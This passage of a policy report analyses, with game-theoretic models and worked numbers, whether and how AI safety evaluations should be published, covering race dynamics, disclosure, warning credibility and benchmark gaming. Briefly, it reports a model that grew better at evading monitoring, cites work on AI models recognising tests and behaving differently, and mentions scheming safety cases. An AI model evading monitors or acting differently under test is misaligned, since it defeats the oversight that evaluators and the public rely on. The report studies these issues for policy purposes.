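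The players' response to their rivals' choices may still be relevant to publishing safeguard tests, which show developers how careful a rival is rather than how advanced it is, as a capability evaluation would. If developers behave like these players, a published result that exposes one company's carelessness could make others careless too. A good result could have the opposite effect, since players whose rivals had played safe were more likely to switch to safe development.

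### Learning from a rival's release

Developers can learn from their rivals about danger as well as capability. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a product now and testing it for another period. A firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market later. But its release also shows everyone whether the product is safe, and because AI companies build their systems in similar ways, the other firm learns something about its own product.

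Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its product is unsafe. Its tests catch half of all unsafe products, and the correlation between its risk and its rival's is 0.5. If its own test finds nothing wrong, the firm lowers its estimate to 33%. The estimate then falls to 14% if the rival's product turns out to be safe, or rises to 60% if the rival's product causes a disaster.

Each firm therefore has a reason to let the other release first. Choi and colleagues find that when tests are poor and risks are similar, fewer firms may release early than would maximize the two firms' joint profit. When tests are good and being first is valuable, both firms may release too soon. In some cases, a firm wants to release early only if it expects its rival to do so, and both would be better off waiting.

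In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits keeps its test result private and its rival learns only from products on the market, so the model does not cover published results. If firms published their tests, they could learn about shared dangers before anybody released anything, a benefit that the race models above leave out. But a rival could infer from a clean result that a release is coming. Choi and colleagues cite work by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti on a similar race to invest in a risky project, where disclosing private information can either reduce or worsen the problem of premature investment.

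### More competitors and faster responses

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. The paper examines policies including mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project, but not disclosure of capabilities, so its results don't directly address publishing evaluations.

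One of their findings may still be relevant. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety should lead its rivals to slow down too. Rivals are more likely to believe a developer's commitment if they can see evidence of its precautions, and a published safety evaluation could provide some.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to modelling disclosure. It finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a safe common pace, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues conclude. In the model, two firms can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. If the risk is high enough, the firms can keep to a safe pace in equilibrium,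 because each can see the other speed up and respond.

Suppose instead that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, when the firm deploys a model. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices. If the threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. A longer delay makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

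The conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each developer choose its safety only once. A developer that learns its rival is close can cut corners, but it cannot offer to slow down if the rival does too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can adjust to each other's behaviour, so information about a rival helps them hold back. Capabilities there become visible automatically and without error after the delay, so the model doesn't cover noisy test results or a firm's own decision about what to reveal.

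### What evaluations add to released models

These arguments matter only if developers learn something new about their rivals from published evaluations. Once a model is on sale, competitors can buy access and run their own tests. They then learn little more about its general ability from a published score, so withholding the score would do little to slow a race.

Evaluations can reveal more when the evaluator has better access than a customer. AISI ran Zero Energy without GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards, so the result showed OpenAI's competitors something about the model's hacking ability that they could not easily have learned from the public version. But OpenAI's own "Critical" rating had already given them some idea of what to expect.

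Unreleased models are the more important case. Fudenberg and Koh note that the models AI companies use internally can be more capable than the ones they have released, and competitors cannot buy access to the internal models. If an evaluator publishes results for an internal model, rivals may learn how close they are months before they could find out from a product.

When Shevlane and colleagues warn that early results could lead a competitor to rush, they are referring to this period before release. In the example with two developers, a developer at 1.6 cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.2 when it learns of an unreleased rival at 1.4. If the result appears only after the developer has tested and released its own model, the developer can no longer cut that model's testing short, though the result may still affect the next one.

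The case for publishing results early is stronger if developers are already trying to slow down together, because each needs to know that the others aren't secretly speeding ahead, and results published only at release may come too late to reassure them. If developers are racing, however, the same early results could make them go faster. An evaluator that can't tell whether developers are racing or cooperating might publish its warnings about danger but withhold details that show how close the developers are to each other.

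## What do developers choose to reveal, and when are they believed?

Unlike an outside evaluator such as AISI, developers have models to sell, and they choose what goes into their own system cards. Readers of those cards have to judge what a developer left out as well as what it published.

### Why silence looks bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a seller who can prove how good a product is will end up telling buyers everything, even if the product is bad. In his example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. He can say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he promises "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have promised seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers always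 assume the worst that fits what they have heard, he does best by telling them the exact number.

This argument is called *unravelling*. To apply it to AI, suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which. They value each developer's product at the score they expect that developer to have. Each developer can either publish its score with proof, at no cost, or stay silent.

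| Scores still unpublished | Value customers put on a silent developer | Highest unpublished score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

In every row but the last, the best silent developer has a higher score than customers assume, so it publishes. That lowers the average score of the developers still silent, which gives the next-best one a reason to publish. The developer with a score of 1 can stay silent, but by then customers know its score anyway.

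*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) gets the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but not misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes that anything hidden is very bad news, so the salesman hides nothing. This result doesn't require competition. Grossman chose as his seller a monopolist who will never see his customers again, because such a seller has the most reason to mislead.

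In Grossman's model, buyers don't need a law that forces sellers to disclose, as long as the law already forbids lying. If AI developers were in the same position, customers could treat every missing safety result as a failed test.

### Where the unravelling stops

Publishing may be expensive. Suppose the expense is equivalent to a loss of 1.2 points for each of the five developers. The developer with a score of 5 still publishes, because 3.8 is better than 3, and so does the one with a score of 4. The developer with a score of 3 would be left with 1.8 if it published, but customers would value it at 2 if it didn't, so it stays silent, as do the two below it. If the loss is more than 2 points, no developer publishes.

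For AI developers, the main drawback of disclosing evidence is probably that it reveals other information too. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that the information needed to show that an AI system is harmless can compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. It can also show rivals how close they are to the developer. Even a careful developer has these reasons to stay silent, so silence is weaker evidence of a bad result.

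Readers may also not know whether the developer ran the test. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, and *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* confirms that unravelling breaks down when the audience is unsure what the other side knows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has tested its model, and that all five scores are equally likely. A developer with a score of 1 or 2 does better by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test and value any silent developer at 2.57. If 90% of developers run the test, only those with a score of 1 stay silent, and customers value a silent developer at 1.71.

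Being able to hide a bad result gives developers a reason to test. In the 50% case, a developer that runs the test gets an average value of 3.43, compared with 2.57 for one that doesn't. If every developer that tested had to publish the result, and customers knew this, both figures would be 3 and a developer would gain nothing from testing.

The argument fails when customers cannot verify a score. Every developer claims a 5, so customers ignore the claims and value everyone at 3. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to check because "best" is vague. He suggests that sellers can offer a warranty instead if buyers can observe failures. Most buyers who can't judge how well a car is built will still notice when it breaks down. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers whenever someone gets past its safeguards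 and steals their data. This wouldn't work for a catastrophe, since the developer might be unable to pay for the damage.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the 1981 papers to AI companies. It argues that these companies are unlikely to choose disclosure because, as the number of users grows, they gain more from making their products seem trustworthy than from helping users check them. A confident tone or a flattering answer may be enough to win users' trust.

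Finally, some readers draw no conclusion from silence. If half of the customers assume that a silent developer is average, developers with scores of 1 and 2 stay silent, and customers value them at 2.25 on average. Full unravelling also takes several rounds of reasoning about what others will conclude. If developers and customers stopped after two rounds, about as far as Cornand and Heinemann's participants got on average, developers with scores of 5 and 4 would publish them and the other three would stay silent.

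Even sophisticated readers can disagree about which result is the worst. If a developer says nothing about a model's hacking ability, a customer who wants a capable model assumes it is weak, and an official who fears capable models assumes it is dangerous. Publishing the result would reassure one of them but confirm the other's suspicion. Unravelling should therefore work better for tests of safeguards, where everyone prefers a high score, than for capability evaluations.

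### What developers leave out

Developers' statements about security are a good example of claims that outsiders can't check. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at how three companies described their protection against theft and misuse:

| Company | What it claimed | The post's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | It had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Nothing substantive on security, and no mention of which attackers it could stop |
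| Google DeepMind | It had reached SL2, the second of five security levels | Not justified but credible, though probably too little protection |
| xAI | A motivated attacker without a government's backing could not steal its critical model information | Very implausible |

Google DeepMind offered no more proof than xAI, but its claim was more believable because it was modest. A company that wanted to exaggerate would have claimed a higher level. These are one author's judgments, and the post does not show that any of the companies was hiding a bad result.

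Whistleblowing policies are easier to publish because they contain no technical secrets. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full policy. OpenAI did so only after the press had revealed the policy's highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company, when it had little left to hide. The other companies kept theirs private even though a well-known index was grading them on it, so either the low grades did not hurt them enough to change their minds, or they expected publishing the full text to look worse than withholding it.

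The same report advises caution in interpreting the failing grades it gave two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The grades depend partly on information sharing and self-governance, which are much less common in Chinese corporate culture. China also regulated advanced AI already, so its companies had less need to regulate themselves. Readers who assumed the worst about everything these companies didn't publish would have penalized them for following local custom.

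Developers do publish some bad news. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had become better at evading one form of monitoring, which customers could hardly have discovered by themselves. Unravelling predicts this kind of disclosure when readers expect a result and would notice if it were missing. But a company might also admit a small fault to make the rest of its report more convincing, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what else the company found.

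A report can mislead even if every number in it is true. In one version of Milgrom's model, the salesman reports his best data and withholds the rest. Suppose a developer publishes only the best result from five equally good tests of the same safeguard, each typically off by one point. On average, that result will be 1.16 points too high, or 1.54 points with ten tests. Readers can subtract this difference if the developer also reports how many tests it ran. Otherwise, the published test looks as reliable to them as any other.

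### Warnings that rivals suspect

A developer that publishes a good safety score wants customers to believe that its model is safe, while one that publishes a warning wants rivals to believe that models are dangerous and may gain if they slow down. This is why coordinated pausing, described earlier, is vulnerable: a leading developer could fake a failed test.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses this suspicion. In its model, two laboratories each have a private system that can warn of danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper argues that a race can make honest warnings look manipulative, so evidence of imminent danger doesn't lead to joint action.

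Some invented numbers show how little suspicion this takes. Suppose the danger is real in one case out of five. A laboratory always warns its rival when the danger is real, but it may also warn when there is none. A safety project that costs 4 would save the rival from a loss of 10 if the danger is real, so the rival acts if it thinks the danger is more than 40% likely to be real.

| How often the laboratory warns when there is no danger | Chance that a warning is true | Does the rival act? |
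| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 100% | Yes |
| 25% of the time | 50% | Yes |
| 50% of the time | 33% | No |
| Always | 20% | No |

Whether the rival heeds a warning depends on how often it thinks the laboratory would send a false one. If it thinks this would happen half the time, it will ignore a true warning even if the laboratory has never sent a false one.

The paper also finds that a laboratory can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing results selectively to make a warning look more severe. In the example of the five tests, a laboratory that passes on only its most alarming result overstates the danger by 1.16 points on average. A rival that expects this will subtract 1.16 points from every warning, including those from a laboratory that ran one test and reported it honestly.

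Some of the suspicion of OpenAI and Anthropic is about money. The full headline of The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) includes the phrase "with an eye on Wall Street". A company that says its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful.

### Why it helps if the rival can check

The early warning paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence. Suppose a laboratory gains 3 if its rival believes a false warning, but loses 6 if the rival finds out, perhaps because nobody will trust it again. A false warning is then worthwhile only if the chance of being found out is below one third. A rival that will run the same test next month can therefore believe the warning, but one two years behind has good reason to doubt it.

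This is unfortunate, because a warning is most valuable to a rival that wouldn't otherwise discover the danger for a long time. A leading developer could make early warnings more credible by giving its rivals the test along with the result, or by letting an outside evaluator repeat the test. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without sharing all the evidence behind it, and that competitors could exchange information a little at a time, each step depending on the last. He points to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions.

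The early warning paper also assesses whether laboratories could manipulate current warning systems. It proposes a simple procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is when an AI secretly works against its developers. An agreed scoring procedure would give laboratories less freedom to decide how alarming their evidence is.

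Being able to check on a rival can also cause delay. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, discusses a model of two firms racing towards a disaster, either of which can stop. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it risks less by waiting for the rival to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early, though very fast detection restores it. This result is compatible with the early warning model because the firms here check each other's actions, while the laboratories in that model check evidence about danger. A rival may be able to confirm within a week that a warning is true and still wait to see whether the laboratory that sent it slows down.

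### When the threshold is too high

Laboratories may not act on a warning even if everyone believes it. The early warning paper describes a trap in which they act only when risk is very high, because they fear losing their position in the race. It calls this *hysteresis*, meaning that the outcome depends on earlier conditions as well as the current evidence.

Suppose a safety project costs a laboratory 2 and avoids a loss of 10 if the danger is real. A laboratory that acts alone also loses 6 to its rival. If both act, the project is worth doing once the danger is 20% likely, but a laboratory that expects to act alone should wait until the danger is 80% likely. If both already use a threshold of 80%, neither has a reason to lower its own, and a convincing warning of a 60% danger changes nothing, though it would have led both to act if they had started with a threshold of 20%. In the release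 game, private doubts led developers to a threshold halfway between the two extremes. Here that would be 50%, still far higher than the laboratories would choose together.

Some public statements imply that no warning could justify a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause", because China won't. If China pulled ahead, he added, "nothing else matters". By contrast, OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks, and compared the race to the Manhattan Project, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

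A small disaster might not get developers out of the trap either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. An accident raises developers' estimates of the danger, but losing the race would still be just as bad for them, so they keep going and sometimes speed up. In the model, an accident slows them only if it is bad enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. In the example above, a laboratory that got back 5 of the 6 points it loses by acting alone would lower its threshold from 80% to 30%, and would then act on the 60% warning.

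### When the truth does harm

So far, readers have been better off when they could believe what a developer told them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which true and verifiable information hurts the side it is supposed to help. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker, who doesn't know which, chooses a major attack, a minor one or none. The table shows what each side gets.

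| Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff if strong | Defender's payoff if weak | Attacker's payoff against a strong defender | Attacker's payoff against a weak defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

An attacker who knows nothing more can expect 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2.

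The defender does worse on average if it has an AI adviser that knows how strong the defender is, wants to help it, and can publish proof. If the defender is strong, the adviser publishes the proof, because the attacker will then stay away and the defender will get 3 instead of 2. But the attacker knows that the adviser would do this, so it takes silence to mean that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. A strong defender gets 3 and a weak one gets −10, an average of −3.5, compared with 2 without the adviser.

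This is unravelling with a harmful result. The adviser would like to stay silent in both cases, but it can't be trusted to do so, because it gains by speaking whenever the defender is strong. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the adviser can solve this problem by committing to silence before it learns how strong the defender is. The attacker then can't infer anything from the silence, so it goes back to the minor attack, and the defender's payoff returns to 2.

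With the same payoffs, the adviser can do even better by committing to publish the result of a rough test. Suppose that 70% of strong defenders and 30% of weak ones pass, and that the adviser promises to publish the result whatever it is and reveal nothing else. After a pass, the attacker thinks the defender is 70% likely to be strong and stays away. After a fail, it thinks the defender is 30% likely to be strong, which is enough for it to prefer a minor attack to a major one. The defender gets 3 half the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.5.

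Telling only the defender may not help either. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the adviser can send the defender a private message, but the attacker knows this and changes its plans, so the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2. Elsewhere in the paper, the adviser helps by publishing some facts and withholding others. In two of four equally likely states, only the defender can use the information, and in the other two only the attacker can. Publishing everything leaves the defender's average payoff at 0.5, the same as publishing nothing, but publishing only in the states where the defender can use the information raises it to 0.75.

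Mattsson and colleagues write about AI systems that advise users, not about developers' safety reports, but a developer guarding its model weights is in a similar position to the defender. If companies with strong security prove it, thieves will learn that the others are easier targets. The Future of Life Institute found companies silent about their spending on weight protection, and that silence may therefore protect the public as well as the companies.

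The example assumes that a weak defender stays weak. A developer exposed as careless could respond by hiring more security staff, which it might not have done otherwise. Publication is therefore less risky when developers have time to fix a weakness before the result comes out, and when the weakness is of little use to an attacker.

Developers have to commit to a publication rule before they see the results, whether the best rule is to publish everything or nothing. A developer that announces which tests it will run and promises to publish all of them gives up the chance to publish only its best results, so readers don't have to guess what is missing. Either promise has to be hard to break, because a developer that promised to publish everything will want to withhold a bad result, and one that promised to publish nothing will want to publish a good one. A contract that gives an outside evaluator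 control over publication would be harder to break than a policy the developer can rewrite.

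## How does publishing scores change the tests and the developers' own testing?

In the models so far, the public score has a fixed precision α and developers' own tests have a fixed precision β. Publication can change both. Developers train their AI models to do well on tests that affect their sales, which can make a score a worse guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Developers that expect a public result may also spend less on their own tests.

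### Why a fixed test rewards only what it covers

In a *held-out test*, the evaluator keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation* that keeping test questions secret solves only part of the problem. A developer that knows which kinds of task a test covers can train its model for those and neglect the rest. The model does get better at the tested kinds of task, so its score is accurate for them, but the score is little guide to how well it does other tasks.

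Truong and colleagues describe this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on average across all the tasks that matter to society, with each task weighted by its importance, but it can test only some of them. It first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then trains the model it expects to score highest. Finally, the evaluator runs the test and publishes the score.

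Suppose ten tasks matter equally, such as refusing dangerous requests in each of ten languages, and the evaluator has tests for four of them. The developer divides its training effort among the ten. Its score on each task, out of 100, is ten times the square root of the percentage of effort it spends on that task.

| What the developer expects the test to cover | Effort on the four tasks | Average score on the four | Average score on all ten |
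| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the four, because the evaluator has published them | 100% | 50 | 20 |
| Probably one of the four (15% each), but perhaps one of the other six (6.7% each) | 77% | 44 | 29 |
| Any of the ten, with equal probability | 40% | 32 | 32 |

The published test produces the highest score and the worst model. Adding more questions in the same four languages would not help, because the developer would still gain nothing from working on the other six. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out tasks that matter. This is a worst-case result, because their proof assumes that an untested task is very important and needs a different model from the one that maximises the score. If training in the four tested languages also improved the model in the other six, the loss would be smaller.

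### What a hidden test can do

In the simplest alternative, the evaluator draws one task at random from its collection and keeps the collection secret. The developer then has to prepare for every task that it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues show that it does best by training for the average of those tasks, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. They write these weights as π̃. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

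4B·TV(μ, π̃)

B is the most that changing the model can alter the score on any single task, which is 100 points in the example. TV, the *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. It is 0 if the developer expects exactly the mix of tasks that society needs, and 1 if the two mixes share no tasks.

The proof compares the developer's model with the best model for society. Replacing society's weights with the developer's changes each model's average score by at most an amount that depends on B and TV. The developer's model is at least as good as the other under the developer's weights, so under society's weights it can be worse by at most the sum of those two changes.

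In the second row of the table, TV is 0.2 and the bound is 80 points, but the actual loss is only about 2 points. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound is informative only when TV is below 0.25. It is more useful for showing that the closer the developer's expectations are to society's needs, the less society can lose.

The evaluator in this example still has tests in only four languages. Hiding them works because the developer doesn't know there are only four, and prepares for six tests that don't exist. If the developer guessed correctly, the result would be the same as in the first row. Hiding tests also can't encourage work on a danger that neither side has thought of.

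### How repeated tests leak

A developer learns what an evaluator can test by watching what it does test. Suppose the evaluator uses k tasks in each round and the developer sees them afterwards. After t rounds, the developer has seen m = kt tasks. Truong and colleagues assume that it starts with the right expectations and gives them as much weight as one observation for each task that matters. What it has seen then gets a weight of m/(m + |F|), where |F| is the number of tasks that matter, and the bound on society's loss becomes

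4B·m/(m + |F|)

The next table takes |F| = 400 and supposes that a model's scores on individual tasks typically differ from its average by 50 points.

| Tasks per round (k) | Typical error of the score | Bound after 1 round | Bound after 12 rounds | First round in which the bound exceeds B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 points | 1% of B | 12% of B | 134th |
| 4 | 25 points | 4% of B | 43% of B | 34th |
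| 32 | about 9 points | 30% of B | more than B | 5th |

Using more tasks makes the score more precise, because chance differences in which tasks are drawn average out, but it also shows the developer more of the collection. An evaluator that publishes a score every month therefore has to choose between a high α now and a test that still encourages broad work next year. These figures are upper limits, so a developer could learn a lot about the test and still do less damage than they indicate.

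The evaluator can make a developer's knowledge of a test outdated by finding gaps in its collection of tasks and filling them. Truong and colleagues suggest finding these gaps through incident reports from users and audits of which languages and skills the tests cover. If a developer gains k observations each round and the evaluator replaces a share ρ of its test mix each round, the number of observations that are still useful levels off at k/ρ instead of growing forever. With k = 4 and ρ = 0.1, it levels off at 40, which an unchanging test would reveal in ten rounds. Replacing tasks helps only if the new ones bring the test closer to what society needs.

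To simulate this with realistic tasks, Truong and colleagues used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from these answers, then simulated an evaluator that could test only four of the skills, using 90 of the simulation's 400 tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

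When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer's model fell short of the best one for society, no matter how many tasks it published. When the test was hidden, the model came close to the best if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own to practise on. A developer that lacked either that knowledge or enough tasks gained much less from preparing broadly.

Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The total loss varied by a factor of about 90 across the settings. It was worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default. Their formula for choosing the number of tasks, k, was only a rough guide. In one setting it gave about 10 tasks, when the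 best number in the simulation was 3. In another it gave about 12, when the best was 34, though a wide range did almost as well.

The experiment used data from real models but assumed the developer's behaviour, so it shows what a calculating developer would do, not what any company has done. Keeping a test up to date is also slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public benchmark collection from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. And if a test is secret, outsiders can't easily check whether it is any good.

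### Hidden tests in a simulated market

Dave and colleagues simulated a whole market to study the effects of held-out tests. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. The developers, funders and regulator are controlled by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others. Customers choose products partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on what the products can actually do.

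For each of 13 benchmarks, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a developer's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark. In the runs with language models, replacing public tests with held-out ones narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). In the runs with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine.

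The gap can widen because the held-out version of a test measures a slightly different mix of abilities from the public one. Suppose developers' models score 80 for reasoning but only 60 for medical knowledge. On a clinical test that puts 65% of its weight on knowledge and 35% on reasoning, they score 67. If the held-out version weights the two equally, they score 70, although they are no better at clinical work. On a test that mainly measures something the models are good at, moving to equal weights lowers the score.

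That difference in weights is an assumption, and the result depends on it. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and hid only the test, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same models differently rather than from developers building different ones. The simulation therefore offers little support for Truong and colleagues' hope that hidden tests will make developers work more broadly. It does suggest that evaluators should check whether a held-out test measures the same thing as the public test it replaces.

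Dave and colleagues say that their simulation does not predict how any real market will behave. They chose the benchmarks' weights by hand and left out developers' internal safety testing. The results also depend on which customers are included, since four of the 13 benchmarks switched between shrinking and widening the gap when it was measured for the most safety-conscious customers alone.

### A leaderboard where developers could practise

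Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its questions come from users and change every day, so developers can't just memorise them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had still found ways to optimise for the leaderboard.

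Developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025. They also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

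LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any developer may test several versions and that this policy has been public since March 2024. It attributes the difference between the identical copies to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. It estimates that a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains only about 11 points, and that new votes then remove the advantage.

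Both sides can be right about the identical copies. Their scores differed by chance, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from the difference. Each copy's margin of error was about 20 points either way. If that was a 95% range, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, for the same reason as the best of five tests in the previous section. More votes per version would shrink this error, which is probably why LMArena's estimate is lower. Singh and colleagues also simulated larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on a variance the researchers picked arbitrarily.

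Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck but not the advantage a model gains from being trained to please voters. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes the leaderboard's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". He also complains that the leaderboard's first reply to the paper didn't address developers picking their best result.

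Developers can also learn what voters ask. They see the questions sent to models that run on their own servers, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed them samples of up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights together received 30%. When the researchers entered three versions of their own model instead of one, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Entering more versions therefore speeds up the leakage that Truong and colleagues model.

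To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues varied the share of leaderboard data used to train a model. When they raised it from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with questions similar to the leaderboard's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard itself. The result still shows that training on questions like those in a test can double a model's score while adding little general ability.

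Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than rivals' models. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. A policy updated in April 2026 requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several private versions, but Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

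A leaderboard of popular answers measures what users prefer, not safety. But if customers or officials relied on a safety ranking in the same way, developers would have the same reasons to enter many versions of a model and train for the questions.

### What this does to precision

A score is less precise when readers can't tell how much of it comes from training for the test, because they can only subtract a bias whose size they know. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores also lose precision when models recognise the test and behave differently in it.

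The precise score from the earlier tables, with α = 4, β = 1 and r = 3/4, has an error variance of 0.25. If training for the test adds an unpredictable error with a variance of 1, the total variance rises to 1.25 and α drops to 0.8. If developers know this and adjust, their average squared error rises from 0.22 to 0.78, which is still better than the 1.00 they would have without a score. If they keep trusting the score as before, their average squared error rises to 1.11. A score that was worth publishing can therefore become harmful if people start training for the test and readers don't notice.

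### Will developers test less?

Private testing costs money, and a developer may do less of it if it expects a good public result. Economists call this *crowding out*. In *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014) show that when people choose how much private information to gather before they act, they may gather the wrong amount even if they use it exactly as society would want.

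In the matching contest from earlier sections, a developer puts a weight κ on its own tests. The error in those tests adds κ²/β to its loss, so a small increase in β saves it κ²/β² per unit. If each unit of precision costs c, the developer keeps improving its tests until that saving equals c. Putting in the equilibrium value of κ gives

β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Without a coordination motive, each unit of public precision replaces one unit of private precision, so accuracy stays the same and the developer saves money. At r = 3/4, each unit of public precision replaces four. Developers that want to match one another care less about what their own tests add, because those tests don't help them predict their rivals as well as the public score does.

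The table shows the results for c = 1 and r = 3/4. Developers put a weight of 1 − r on getting the precaution right, so their total loss is a quarter of the squared error plus the cost of their tests.

| Precision of public score (α) | Private precision developers choose (β) | Squared error | Squared error if β stayed at 1 | Developers' total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no score) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
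| 0.1 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The vague score now reduces accuracy much more. It more than doubles the squared error, compared with a one-third increase with fixed private tests. The score's precision has to reach 1, instead of 0.5, before precautions are as accurate as they were without it.

Yet developers are better off in every row. Without a score, each chooses a private precision of 1, partly to win the matching contest, although 0.5 would be best for them as a group. The score saves them some of that wasted effort. *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition* (Colombo and Femminis, 2007) also finds that more public precision raises welfare, however strong the motive to match, if public precision costs no more to produce than private precision.

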